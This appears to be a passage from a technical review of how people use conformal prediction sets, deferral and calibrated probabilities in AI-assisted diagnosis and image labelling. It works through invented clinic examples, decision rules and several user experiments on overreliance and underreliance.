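The sets contain the right diagnosis for 114 of the 120 patients, so coverage is 95%. If every wrong diagnosis counts as a loss of 1, a doctor without the sets should always diagnose A. She is then wrong for 60 patients, so R∅ is 1/2. An ideal user of the sets gets 38 + 24 + 18 = 80 patients right, so R is 1/3 and the sets are worth 1/6, or 20 extra right diagnoses. If a doctor would always diagnose A without the sets but gets fewer than 60 patients right with them, the way she relies on them leaves her worse off than ignoring them would.

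But the ideal user needs the whole table, and a real doctor sees only the set. Another model could return {B, C} for just as many patients and leave out the right diagnosis just as rarely, but with B right more often than C. The doctor would see the same set from either model but should answer differently, so a set has no single best use. Calibrated probabilities don't have this problem. If a doctor sees a calibrated probability for each disease and has no other information about the patient, the best policy is to take the action with the lowest expected loss.

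### Three ways to use the same set

In Hullman and colleagues' example, the doctor who checked her earlier judgement against {B, C} kept her original ratio of B to C and arrived at about 63% for B, 32% for C and 5% for A. This would be correct if the model's sets never overlapped, but real prediction sets overlap. In the invented clinic, A appears in both {A} and {A, B}. Most patients with A get {A}, so {A, B} is evidence that the patient has something other than A. A doctor who keeps her original ratio ignores this evidence and diagnoses A whenever she sees {A, B}. She gets 72 of the 120 patients right, which is better than 60 but well short of 80.

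The doctor who takes the set as final and treats its members as equally likely would get 76 of the clinic's patients right on average, more than the doctor who remembered how common the diseases were. But if the model always returned {A, B, C}, she would get only a third of her patients right, while a doctor who always diagnosed A would get half. Hullman and colleagues say that whether such strategies do better or worse than ignoring the set depends on the situation.

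Her strategy may still make sense when there are many possible labels, because a person might reasonably accept a few more mistakes to get a short list. We should call this overreliance only if the harm from those mistakes outweighs the benefit of the effort saved.

The very cautious doctor looks only at each action's worst result within the set. To see how this differs from the other two strategies, suppose that the doctor chooses a treatment instead of a diagnosis, with these invented losses:

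| Action | Loss if A | Loss if B | Loss if C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat for B | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Treat for C | 100 | 16 | 0 |
| Treat for B and C together | 100 | 12 | 12 |
| Refer to a specialist | 2 | 14 | 14 |

Before she sees the set, A has a probability of one half and referral is clearly the best action, with an expected loss of 8. After she sees {B, C}, the best action depends on how she uses the set. The next table shows the lowest loss in each column in bold. Its last column uses a rule described below.

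| Action | Check earlier judgement | Treat members as equally likely | Worst case in the set | Worst case plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat for B | **11.3** | 10 | 20 | 24 |
| Treat for C | 15.1 | **8** | 16 | 20.2 |
| Treat for B and C together | 16.4 | 12 | **12** | 16.4 |
| Refer to a specialist | 13.4 | 14 | 14 | **14** |

The doctor who checks her earlier judgement treats for B. This is the best choice if B is twice as likely as C and the chance of A is at most about 7%. If the chance of A is higher, she should refer the patient, and treating for B is overreliance. The model's 95% is an average over all its sets, so {B, C} may miss the right answer more than 5% of the time, and a small increase would put the chance of A above 7%.

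The doctor who assumes the members are equally likely treats for C. In the invented clinic this is the best response to {B, C}, so she chooses the right action despite her wrong beliefs. The danger is that she gives A no probability, so she would still treat for C even if the loss from missing A were 10,000 instead of 100.

The cautious doctor treats for B and C together. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that her rule is the best one under certain assumptions. The error rate must be below 50%, and she must know nothing about the diagnosis apart from the set and its coverage. She must also want the best result she can count on with a probability of, say, 95%, however bad the other 5% are. People in finance call this measure value at risk. Keeping to the set is not overreliance for a doctor who meets these conditions, but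 it is if she cares about the remaining 5% or ignores other evidence about the patient.

Kiyani and colleagues also tested the rule on chest X-rays, with four possible conditions and four possible actions. A policy that treated the model's recalibrated probabilities as correct had the highest average benefit, but it chose to do nothing for more than 60% of the patients with COVID-19. The worst-case rule, combined with sets designed for it and an error rate of 2%, cut this to below 10% and reduced the average benefit by less than 5%. A computer applied the rule to labelled images, so these results do not show whether doctors would use the rule or apply it correctly.

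Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, object that the rule ignores rare disasters outside the set. They assume that the decision maker wants to keep her average loss low in the worst situation that the coverage allows. For each action, let L_in be the largest loss if the truth is inside the set, and L_out the largest loss if it is outside. The action's worst possible average loss is then

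L_in + α × max(L_out − L_in, 0).

With an error rate of 5%, treating for B and C together scores 12 + 0.05 × (100 − 12) = 16.4. Referral scores 14 with no penalty, because its largest loss occurs with a condition in the set. The 5% chance of missing A is enough to change the decision from treatment to referral.

Wang and Dobriban repeated the X-ray test after multiplying the losses from severe errors by ten. As the allowed error rate rose, losses grew sharply under Kiyani and colleagues' method but stayed stable under the new one, which almost eliminated the worst mistakes. With the original losses, the two methods had similar worst-case results, and the new one had a slightly higher average loss but fewer severe mistakes. The proof for the new rule assumes 95% coverage for each kind of case, which is generally impossible to guarantee. Like the older rule, it does not use what the doctor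 knows about the patient.

### Information the model lacks

Whether a doctor should ever overrule the set depends largely on whether she has information that the model lacks. If she doesn't, Hullman and colleagues expect the best decisions to come from the model alone, because many studies have found that human judgement tends to do worse than statistical prediction when both use the same information. But doctors often have more information, such as a patient's answers to their questions when the model has only a photograph.

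Suppose a model assigns a 20% probability of Lyme disease to each of 100 patients with similar rashes, and 20 of them do have it. The model is perfectly calibrated on these patients. It returns a set that leaves out Lyme disease but contains the right diagnosis for the other 80 patients, so coverage is 80%. The doctor then asks each patient whether they have had a tick bite.

| Patient's answer | Patients | With Lyme disease | Coverage of the set |
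|---|---|---|---|
| Tick bite | 25 | 18 | 28% |
| No tick bite | 75 | 2 | 97% |
| All patients | 100 | 20 | 80% |

Suppose the doctor treats for Lyme disease only when it is more likely than not. If she accepts the model's 20% for every patient, she treats nobody and makes 20 mistakes. If she instead treats the patients who report a tick bite, she makes 9 mistakes, treating 7 people unnecessarily and missing 2 who have the disease. The model's probability is correct for the group as a whole but wrong both for patients with a bite and for those without one. Keeping to the set is clearly overreliance for the patients with a bite but sensible for the others. If she used the bite information well, her adoption rate would fall from 100% to 75%, and a researcher who didn't know about the bites might mistake this for underreliance.

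In practice, what the person knows often takes the form of a hunch, and combining a hunch with a model's confidence can be surprisingly hard. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, studied yes-or-no decisions in which the model gives a probability of yes. They assume that a sensible person becomes more inclined to say yes as the model's confidence or her own goes up. They prove that, even with perfectly calibrated confidence, there are situations in which no one who behaves this way can make the best decisions. Here is an invented example with 200 cases, showing how often the right answer is yes:

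| | Person leans towards no | Person leans towards yes |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives yes 40% | 10 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Model gives yes 60% | 36 of 50 | 24 of 50 |

The model is calibrated, because yes is right in 40 of the 100 cases in the top row and 60 of the 100 in the bottom row. The person's hunches are useful too, since yes is right in 54% of the cases where she leans towards it and 46% of the others. But when she leans towards yes, she should say yes if the model gives yes a 40% chance and no if it gives 60%. This could happen if the same misleading feature tends to push both her and the model towards yes. Hardly anyone would discover this rule, and a person who followed the model more as its confidence rose would seem to be relying on it sensibly.

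Their remedy is to adjust the model's confidence to account for the person's own confidence. The right answer should never become less likely to be yes when either the model or the person becomes more confident of yes. If this holds, there is always a best policy that a sensible person could follow. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that the best policy can be learned more efficiently when this alignment is perfect. Both results concern yes-or-no predictions. Applying the remedy to prediction sets would require recording the person's own judgement before the set appears.

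## Do people decide better with a set?

The experiment on trust found no difference in accuracy between single answers and prediction sets, but it was too small to settle the question. With 15 people in each group, a standard test would detect a medium-sized difference only about one time in four. Two much larger experiments from 2024 provide better evidence. In one, short sets helped people more than lists of three answers did. In the other, sets worked better than the other displays on badly corrupted pictures but worse on some easy ones. Both teams preregistered their experiments, publishing their planned analysis before collecting the data.

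### Three tasks with short sets

Cresswell and colleagues recruited 450 people through Prolific and gave each of them one of the three tasks introduced earlier: naming objects photographed from awkward angles, emotions in Reddit comments, or types of entity in Wikipedia sentences. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three likeliest answers and 50 saw a RAPS set. After 20 practice questions, each person answered 50 more, or 100 in the object task, where each photograph appeared for only 0.22 seconds. Right answers earned a bonus. People chose from 20 objects, 10 emotions or 20 types of entity. (The paper's main text gives 10 types of entity, but its appendix lists 20.)

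The sets and the top-3 lists had matching error rates, so any advantage of the sets could not come from containing the right answer more often. Both displays came with a coverage figure, and neither showed the model's ranking or its softmax values.

The table gives each difference in accuracy as Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

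| Comparison | Objects | Emotions | Entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-3 lists against no help | 0.3 (p = 0.1) | 0.8 (p < 0.001) | 0.6 (p = 0.003) |
| Sets against no help | 0.8 (p < 0.001) | 1.0 (p < 0.001) | 1.0 (p < 0.001) |
| Sets against top-3 lists | 0.5 (p = 0.01) | 0.4 (p = 0.02) | 0.7 (p < 0.001) |

On the emotion task, people shown prediction sets were right 59.1% of the time, and people shown top-3 lists were right 55.4% of the time. The effect sizes imply that people without help were right about 48% of the time. Most of the benefit therefore came from seeing any short list, and the sets added roughly four points.

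The p-values come from one-sided tests, but sets still beat top-3 lists at the usual 0.05 threshold on all three tasks if the p-values are doubled. The team departed from its published plan by replacing a collection of tweets that turned out to include many in other languages and by using a simpler statistical test. Neither change looks like an attempt to steer the result.

Sets did not reliably save time. People with sets were clearly faster than both other groups on entities (d = 0.9). On emotions, people without help had the lowest average time, but the differences were not significant.

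A follow-up experiment supports the finding that sets are better than no help. For *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) recruited 600 new people for three new tasks: naming a person's occupation from a photograph, naming it from a short biography, and naming the emotion in an actor's voice. Ordinary conformal sets with a target coverage of 90% raised the estimated odds of a right answer by between 6% and 63%, depending on the task and on the age or gender of the person described. Someone who would be right half the time alone would be right between 51% and 62% of the time with a set. Several of the smaller gains could be due to chance. The experiment had no top-k group, so it doesn't show whether sets are better than fixed-length lists.

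### How people relied on the short sets

In the first experiment, Cresswell and colleagues also measured the adoption rate and found that people who were shown sets chose an answer from the set about as often as the stated coverage would suggest.

| Task | Stated coverage | Adoption rate, sets | Adoption rate, top-3 lists | Right answer in top 3 on test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94% | 95% | 97% | 95.0% |
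| Emotions | 92% | 92% | 94% | 94.4% |
| Entities | 98% | 99% | 99% | 98.3% |

They suggest that people may use the varying length of the sets to judge when to trust them, because people with top-3 lists stayed inside the list more often than its stated coverage warranted. The evidence for this is thin. The stated coverage came from the calibration data, and on emotions the top-3 lists contained the right answer more often than that in the test cases. Compared with the lists' actual coverage in the test cases, only the two-point excess on objects remains. Even if people stayed inside the set as often as it contained the right answer, that wouldn't prove good judgement, since they may leave it in the wrong cases.

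The participants also had the unusual advantage of seeing the right answer after every question, including the practice ones, so they could learn both the task and how far to rely on the model. A doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a diagnosis was right, or may never find out.

The emotion task shows that a high adoption rate can include many wrong answers. If 92% of answers were in the set and 59.1% were right, then at least 33% were wrong answers taken from the set. The sets lacked the right answer in only about 8% of cases. So for at least a quarter of the comments, the set included the right emotion but the person picked another one from the set.

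People would have done better on this task if they had followed the model more closely. The model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time, eight percentage points more often than people who were shown sets. This is underreliance by the definition used here, but it was partly caused by how the sets were displayed. They listed the emotions in a fixed order, so people couldn't tell which answer the model ranked first unless the set contained only one.

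The model's lead on this task may also overstate its ability to recognize emotions, because its developers trained it on comments from the same collection and it could learn the annotators' habits. For example, one comment read "You're right, it's relatable. Hope everything's OK for you", and the set contained admiration, approval and optimism. The official answer was optimism, but a sensible reader could easily choose approval.

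Showing the model's ranking would let people follow its first choice, but they might follow it too readily. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people the two most likely answers from GPT-5-mini, a language model, with a short explanation of each. On questions where the model was least confident, this raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the model's main answer was right, and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. People tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

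The object task also showed signs of overreliance. The model often misnamed bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and cellphones, and people given sets tended to do worse on these than people working alone. On some other objects, such as backpacks and candles, people given sets did better than either the model or people working alone. Cresswell and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it is more tentative than the main result.

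### Set size and mental effort

Cresswell and colleagues recruited another 150 people and changed the model's output to see what makes a set useful. For the emotion task, they tuned RAPS less carefully, which increased the average set from 2.49 to 2.77 answers. People's accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. A drop of this size could easily be chance, but it may have happened because the less careful version produced fewer sets with a single answer, on which people did best. With sets of any given size, people did about equally well under both versions.

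The object task used a weaker model, whose most likely answer was right 61.1% of the time instead of 83.3%. People shown sets gained much more from the stronger model than people shown top-3 lists, even though coverage rose by a similar amount for both displays. A stronger model produces more sets with only one answer, while top-3 lists stay the same length.

On all three tasks, sets had their largest advantage over the other displays when the set held one answer. But a one-answer set is a top-1 answer with a signal that the model is fairly sure. The experiment had no top-1 group, so we can't tell whether a single answer marked "confident" or "unsure" would have helped as much.

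Easy questions tend to produce small sets, and people do better on easy questions anyway. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) accounts for this by comparing pictures of similar difficulty, using data from an earlier experiment with people. When sets contained the right label, people were more accurate with smaller ones, as long as the task was not too easy. The follow-up by Cresswell and colleagues found a similar pattern. The groups that gained most from sets tended to have smaller sets and more one-answer sets, while differences in coverage did not correspond to differences in gains.

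Mental effort is a plausible explanation. Hullman and colleagues describe a person who weighs the reward for a right answer against the effort of thinking about it. With about 1,000 possible labels, considering all of them takes more effort than the reward justifies, so it is rational to check only a few and accept a less certain answer. A short set narrows the options so that she can focus on the labels that remain, but a set of 90 labels leaves her with much of the original work. The experiments fit this account but don't test it directly, because they measured accuracy and time, not effort.

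### A thousand labels and corrupted pictures

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues tested sets of very different lengths. They asked 600 people to label ImageNet photographs, choosing from 1,000 labels that could be searched by keyword or browsed as a tree of categories. People were split evenly into four groups: one had no help, and the others saw the top-1 answer, the top 10 answers, or a RAPS set with a target coverage of 95%. The RAPS sets listed labels in order of the model's confidence but, unlike the top-1 and top-10 displays, did not include softmax values.

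Each person labelled 16 pictures and earned 25 cents for each correct label. The screen showed a running total of their earnings, which presumably let them tell whether each label was correct. Twelve of the pictures had artificial blur, snow or frost added at the highest strength, which made them out-of-distribution, or unlike the pictures used to train and calibrate the model.

The team also sorted the pictures by difficulty, counting a picture as hard if the model gave the right label a softmax value below about 0.49. The hard pictures were therefore, by definition, ones on which the model did badly. Finally, the team separated pictures with shorter sets from those with longer sets. This made eight groups of ten pictures, and each person saw one picture from each normal group and three from each corrupted group.

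| Pictures | Sets | Top-1 right | Right label in top 10 | Right label in set | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, easy | Shorter | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2.6 |
| Normal, easy | Longer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 19.5 |
| Normal, hard | Shorter | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 8.0 |
| Normal, hard | Longer | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 51.5 |
| Corrupted, easy | Shorter | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5.0 |
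| Corrupted, easy | Longer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 28.1 |
| Corrupted, hard | Shorter | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 30.1 |
| Corrupted, hard | Longer | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 90.8 |

Over all the pictures, people were right 41% of the time without help, 63% with top-1, 64% with top-10 and 66% with sets. All three displays improved accuracy substantially, and the differences among them were small. On normal pictures, people with sets were right 73% of the time, the same as the model's likeliest answer. On corrupted pictures, they were right 63% of the time, compared with 52% for the model and 38% for people without help.

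The averages hide large differences between groups of pictures. On easy corrupted pictures, people with the top-1 answer were right 89.6% of the time, people with the top 10 answers 85.7% and people with sets 79.5%. The model's first choice was always right on these pictures and appeared in every display, so people with sets did worse than the top-1 group because they chose another label more often. The extra labels probably distracted them, and they had no softmax values showing how much higher the model scored its first choice than the others.

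On hard normal pictures with shorter sets, people were 74.2% accurate when shown sets, compared with 64.5% for top-10 and 55.6% for top-1, though the uncertainty ranges for sets and top-10 overlap. With longer sets, which averaged about 51 labels, accuracy fell to 52.8%.

People often missed the right label even when it was on the screen. When people mislabelled a normal picture, the right label was in the set 60% of the time for those shown sets, and in the list 80% of the time for those shown top-10 lists.

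### Why sets won on hard corrupted pictures

The most striking differences came from the hard corrupted pictures:

| Display | Accuracy, shorter sets (about 30 labels) | Accuracy, longer sets (about 91 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| Top-1 | 16.9% | 40.9% |
| Top-10 | 36.3% | 30.1% |
| Prediction set | 45.1% | 51.1% |

In the first column, sets almost doubled accuracy compared with no help. In the second, people with sets did about as well as people with no help, even though nine of the ten sets contained the right label.

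The other displays lowered accuracy in the second column. The top-1 answer, which was wrong for nine pictures out of ten, lowered it by 11 points. The top-10 list, which lacked the right label for eight out of ten, lowered it by 22 points. Because the team assigned people to displays at random, the group without help shows roughly how the others would have done alone, so these drops are good evidence of overreliance. Ten plausible wrong labels seem to have misled people more than one did, perhaps because a single label is easier to reject. People with the top-1 answer were much more likely to report searching the tree of categories for a better match.

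This comparison doesn't show that sets protect people from a failing model. The sets shown for these pictures still had 90% coverage, while the top-10 lists had 60% in the first column and 20% in the second. The sets kept their coverage by growing to 30 or 91 labels, and a top-30 or top-90 list might have done as well. The displays also differed in whether they showed softmax values, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a set's varying length. Cresswell and colleagues avoided this problem by matching coverage.

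Even 90% coverage was higher than these sets would usually achieve. For the five kinds of corruption, coverage over all the available pictures ranged from 72% to 91% and averaged about 80%. It would be lower still on the hard pictures, because almost all the pictures whose sets omit the right label are ones the model finds hard. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit may depend on coverage staying high. They wrote in one version of the abstract that sets "excel" on out-of-distribution pictures, but the wording in another version, that sets "offer some advantage" in the setting they studied, fits the evidence better.

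The results also depend on which pictures were used. People without help were right more than twice as often in the second column as in the first, although both groups of pictures were hard for the model. Each column is based on ten pictures, and the statistical analysis accounted for differences between people but not for the choice of pictures. The reported intervals therefore understate the uncertainty about how well sets would work on other corrupted pictures.

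### Reliance and willingness to pay

Zhang and colleagues also counted the people who took every one of their answers from the display:

| Display | Every answer on normal pictures | Every answer on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | 39% | 3% |
| Top-10 | 95% | 25% |
| Prediction set | 90% | 48% |

People relied less on all three displays when the pictures were corrupted. On these pictures, people shown sets were the most likely to take every answer from the display, but not necessarily because they trusted it more. Their sets averaged nearly 40 labels, so they were more likely than a top-10 list to include whatever label a person already had in mind.

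Choosing only from the displayed labels was also riskier with a top-10 list than with a set. On the 12 corrupted pictures, a top-10 list left out the right label 3.6 times on average, so someone who always chose from the list would make at least that many mistakes on average. A set left it out only 0.6 times. The quarter of the top-10 group who always chose from the list were therefore relying on it too much, while always choosing from the set was a reasonable policy for anyone who struggled to recognize the pictures.

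After the last picture, the team asked people how much of a possible $8 in earnings they would pay to keep the same display for another 16 pictures. The average was $1.78 for sets, $1.84 for top-10 and $1.70 for top-1, differences that could easily be due to chance. This is no evidence that people value sets more than other displays, although people who saw sets in the CIFAR-100 experiment reported much more trust. The two results are compatible, because people can trust a display without expecting it to earn them more money, and nobody in either experiment compared a set with another display.

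All three averages were about twice the 86 to 98 cents that the displays added to people's bonuses, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that people may overvalue all of the displays. But half the people with sets offered a dollar or less, close to what the sets were worth, and a minority who offered much more pulled the average up. The measure is also rough, because people could not know how they would have done without the display.

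### Reconciling the two experiments

The experiments seem to disagree about whether sets are better than lists of fixed length, but they tested different things:

| | Cresswell and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 10 or 20 | 1,000 |
| Average set size | 1.7 to 2.5 | 2.6 to 91, depending on the pictures |
| Fixed-length displays | Top-3, with matched coverage | Top-1 and top-10, with softmax values |
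| Ranking visible in the set | No | Yes |
| Feedback | Right answer after every question | Running total of earnings |
| Choice of cases | Random | Equal numbers of easy and hard, and of shorter and longer sets |

Set size explains much of the difference. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people did better with sets than with either of the other displays when the sets were fairly short and the pictures were hard but undamaged, as the earlier tasks suggested they would. They did worse with sets when the model's first answer was right and the set added several others. This rarely happened in the experiment by Cresswell and colleagues, because their model usually returned a single answer when it was sure.

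The choice of pictures made long sets more common than they would be in normal use. Of the 25,000 undamaged pictures available to Zhang and colleagues, 56% had sets with at most one label, and only 7% had sets with more than 45. In the experiment, one undamaged picture in four came from the group whose sets averaged 51 labels. A person using this model on ordinary photographs would mostly see single answers, so the finding that sets did no better than top-1 on undamaged pictures may not apply. Sets would also differ less from a top-1 display, and any advantage would have to come from the minority of harder pictures.

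Hullman and colleagues warn against using any single experiment to decide which coverage level or version of the method is best for people, because people probably use sets differently in different tasks. Both experiments used lay people and tasks in which every mistake counted equally, so they don't show what would happen if one kind of mistake were much worse than another. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test sets whose coverage had collapsed along with the model's accuracy, which is when relying on a set would be most dangerous.

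## What do people do when the right answer is missing from the set?

Most people pick a wrong answer from the set. In the second experiment by Babbar and colleagues, people chose a label from the set 93% of the time when the right answer was missing. The pictures were hard, and most people would probably have mislabelled them without a set too, so this figure likely overstates overreliance. The sets seem to have lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

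The experiment compared ordinary RAPS sets with D-CP, which shows sets for some cases and defers the others to the person without showing a prediction.

### How deferral shortens the remaining sets

Conformal sets can be long. On CIFAR-100, one conformal method returned more than 15 labels for a fifth of the pictures. An obvious remedy is to defer on the cases with the longest sets. But the other sets would stay as long as before, the coverage guarantee would no longer apply, and the person might be unable to label the deferred cases. D-CP instead applies its deferral rule before calibration:

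1. Train the classifier with an extra output for "defer" beside the hundred labels. Training pushes up the value of the right label on every picture. It also pushes up the value of "defer" on pictures that the person would label correctly.
2. Run the classifier on the calibration data and discard every case on which "defer" gets the highest value.
3. Compute the threshold from the remaining cases in the usual way.
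4. For a new case, defer if "defer" gets the highest value, and otherwise show the set.

The second step shortens the sets. In the earlier example with nine wildlife photographs and a target coverage of 80%, an animal needed a softmax value of at least 0.30 to enter a set. Suppose the classifier defers on the two photographs where the right animal had the lowest values, 0.30 and 0.14. Seven photographs remain, the position becomes ⌈8 × 0.8⌉ = 7, and the seventh score is 0.51, so an animal now needs at least 0.49. A new photograph with values of 0.55 for fox and 0.35 for dog would have had the set {fox, dog} before, but now gets only {fox}.

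The coverage guarantee still holds for the cases that get a set, because the deferral rule depends only on the picture and is applied the same way to calibration cases and new cases. On CIFAR-100, deferring on 20% of the pictures cut the average RAPS set from 3.75 labels to 2.36. Part of this drop comes from leaving out hard pictures, which tend to have long sets.

Babbar and colleagues also offer a proof that the sets remaining after deferral contain fewer wrong labels on average, provided the classifier does better on the cases it keeps. The proof has a gap because it assumes that if the average softmax value of the correct labels rises, the threshold for including a label must rise too. A rule that deferred only cases of middling difficulty could raise the average while making the hardest cases a larger share of the rest, which could lower the threshold and enlarge the sets.

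### The second experiment

One group saw ordinary RAPS sets beside 15 CIFAR-100 pictures, and the other saw the D-CP output for the same pictures. For 12 pictures, both sets contained the right label and the D-CP set was shorter. For the other three, the ordinary set contained only wrong labels and D-CP deferred.

Participants read above each set that the classifier was 90% sure it contained the true answer. Screenshots show that the first experiment used similar wording, so the 90% figure may have contributed to the extra trust there. For a picture of a forest, the ordinary set was willow tree, snake, ray, crocodile and lizard. The D-CP group instead read that the classifier was really unsure and was deferring "to avoid misleading you with wrong suggestions".

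The paper's participant counts are inconsistent. The main text gives 60 people in two groups and an appendix table gives 30 per group, but a caption gives 15 per group. The abstract gives a total of 120 people, while the studies described in the paper add up to 110. The statistics fit 30 per group. The reported effect size for trust would then give a p-value of about 0.005, close to the printed 0.006, whereas 15 per group would give about 0.05.

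| Measure | Ordinary sets | D-CP | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all 15 pictures | 67% | 76% | 0.002 |
| Accuracy, 12 pictures with the right label in both sets | 81% | 88% | 0.058 |
| Usefulness (1 to 10) | 6.32 | 7.93 | below 0.001 |
| Confidence (1 to 10) | 7.28 | 7.31 | 0.862 |
| Trust in the model (1 to 10) | 6.87 | 8.00 | 0.006 |

Between five and six of the nine points of extra accuracy came from the 12 pictures with shorter sets, and the rest came from the three deferrals.

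As in the first experiment, the choice of pictures favoured one of the displays. Every set that D-CP showed contained the right label, and every deferral replaced a misleading set. In normal use, the rule would sometimes withhold good sets and show misleading ones. Cresswell and colleagues object that picking pictures by hand invalidates the coverage guarantee. The ordinary sets missed the right answer on 20% of the pictures, twice the stated rate. The nine-point gain is therefore a poor guide to what D-CP would achieve on ordinary pictures.

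### How much of this was overreliance?

On the three pictures with misleading sets, 93.3% of the answers were wrong labels from the set, so at most 6.7% were right. To find out how much harm the sets did, we need to know how people would have done without them. The D-CP group labelled the same pictures without a set. The paper doesn't report their accuracy on these three pictures, but we can work it out from the averages:

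- Over all 15 pictures, each person gave 15 × 0.76 = 11.40 right answers on average.
- On the 12 pictures with sets, each person gave 12 × 0.88 = 10.56.
- That leaves 0.84 right answers on the three deferred pictures, or 28%.

Rounding could put each published average off by up to 0.005. Together, these errors could shift the result by (0.075 + 0.06) / 3 = 0.045, so the true figure lies between 23.5% and 32.5%. The same subtraction for the group with ordinary sets gives 11%, with a range of 6.5% to 15.5%, which barely includes the limit of 6.7%. The misleading sets therefore led to a loss of about 17 to 21 points.

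So about 72 of every 100 answers would have been wrong even without the set, and for those the set could only change which mistake people made. Roughly 20 were overreliance, meaning that people did worse than they would have without the set. Those 20 are a small part of the 93, but they are most of the 28 answers that people would otherwise have gotten right. Misleading top-10 lists caused a similar loss in the ImageNet experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

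These three pictures were much harder than usual. When 20 people labeled 15 random CIFAR-100 pictures without help in a test by Babbar and colleagues, they got 69% right. Models and people often struggle with the same cases. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Bondi, Koster and colleagues asked 198 people whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. Without seeing the model's answer, people were right 66.3% of the time on photographs the model classified correctly and 50.5% of the time, no better than guessing, on those it got wrong. If this is typical, sets will tend to miss the right answer when people have little chance of finding it themselves.

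The ratings are more worrying. Applying the same subtraction to them gives the following averages:

| | Ordinary set with the right answer (12 pictures) | Ordinary set without it (3 pictures) | Deferral message (same 3 pictures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 81% | at most 7% | about 28% |
| Confidence | 7.3 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| Usefulness | 6.2 | 6.8 | not asked |

People were almost as confident when the set misled them as when it contained the right answer, and they rated the misleading sets as slightly more useful. They probably welcomed any suggestion on a hard picture, and they had no feedback to correct their impression of the sets. People who saw the deferral message were much less confident, although they were right far more often.

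How people read sets may help explain why so few looked outside them. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, about 39% of people shown sets said they looked at the predictions first and then assessed them, while about 23% said they formed their own idea first. Someone who starts from "willow tree, snake, ray, crocodile, lizard" may settle on willow tree without thinking of a forest. People are also more likely to follow a model when they are unsure. In the experiment by Bondi and colleagues, seeing the model's answer raised agreement with it by 11.6 points when people were unsure and by 4.5 points when they were confident.

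### Is a deferral message the same as no help?

The estimate of 20 points assumes that people who read the deferral message did as well as they would have with no model. Two experiments on single predictions suggest that this assumption is only roughly true.

Bondi and colleagues used photographs on which their model had deferred, and varied whether people saw the model's answer, a message that it had deferred, both or neither. People were right 58.4% of the time when shown neither and 61.9% when told only that the model had deferred. The message may have led them to expect a hard photograph and look more carefully. On photographs the model got wrong, showing its answer alone lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points compared with showing nothing.

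In a medical task, deferral did not fully restore clinicians' unaided performance. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The model predicted separately whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient could have any combination of these or none. One group saw all the predictions, and the other saw "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones and a few of the right ones. The figures below cover only the predictions marked for withholding.

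| | No AI | Mostly wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferral removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Some clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to tick a box confirming that it expressed no opinion. The predictions still on screen may also have drawn attention to the other conditions. All clinicians saw the cases without AI first, so the comparison with unaided work could partly reflect the order of the cases. Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned clinicians to the two AI groups, so the comparison between those groups doesn't have this problem.

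Jabbour and colleagues withheld only part of an answer, while D-CP withholds all of it, so the forest picture is closer to the wildlife task. If the message also helped people in the wildlife task, those with no model at all would have got slightly less than 28% right, and the misleading sets reduced accuracy by slightly less than the estimate suggests.

### Wrong choices from sets that contain the right answer

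People also made more mistakes with longer sets when the right answer was available. On the 12 pictures where both sets contained the right answer, people shown ordinary sets chose a wrong label from the set 18.9% of the time, compared with 6.3% in the D-CP group.

This threefold difference overstates the benefit of shorter sets. People have fewer chances to choose a wrong label from a set that contains fewer of them, and no chance if the set contains only the right label. With ordinary sets, 19% of answers were wrong, and practically all of those came from the set. With D-CP, 12% were wrong, and about half of those came from outside the set. Shorter sets therefore seem to have prevented some mistakes and replaced others with mistakes in which people rejected a set that contained the right answer.

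*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, in which 2,751 people gave 194,407 answers while sorting distorted photographs into 16 categories. The paper also separates answers by whether the set contained the right label. In one version, people could choose "Other" and name a label outside the set. They gave the right answer when the set omitted it less often than they gave a wrong answer when the set included the right one.

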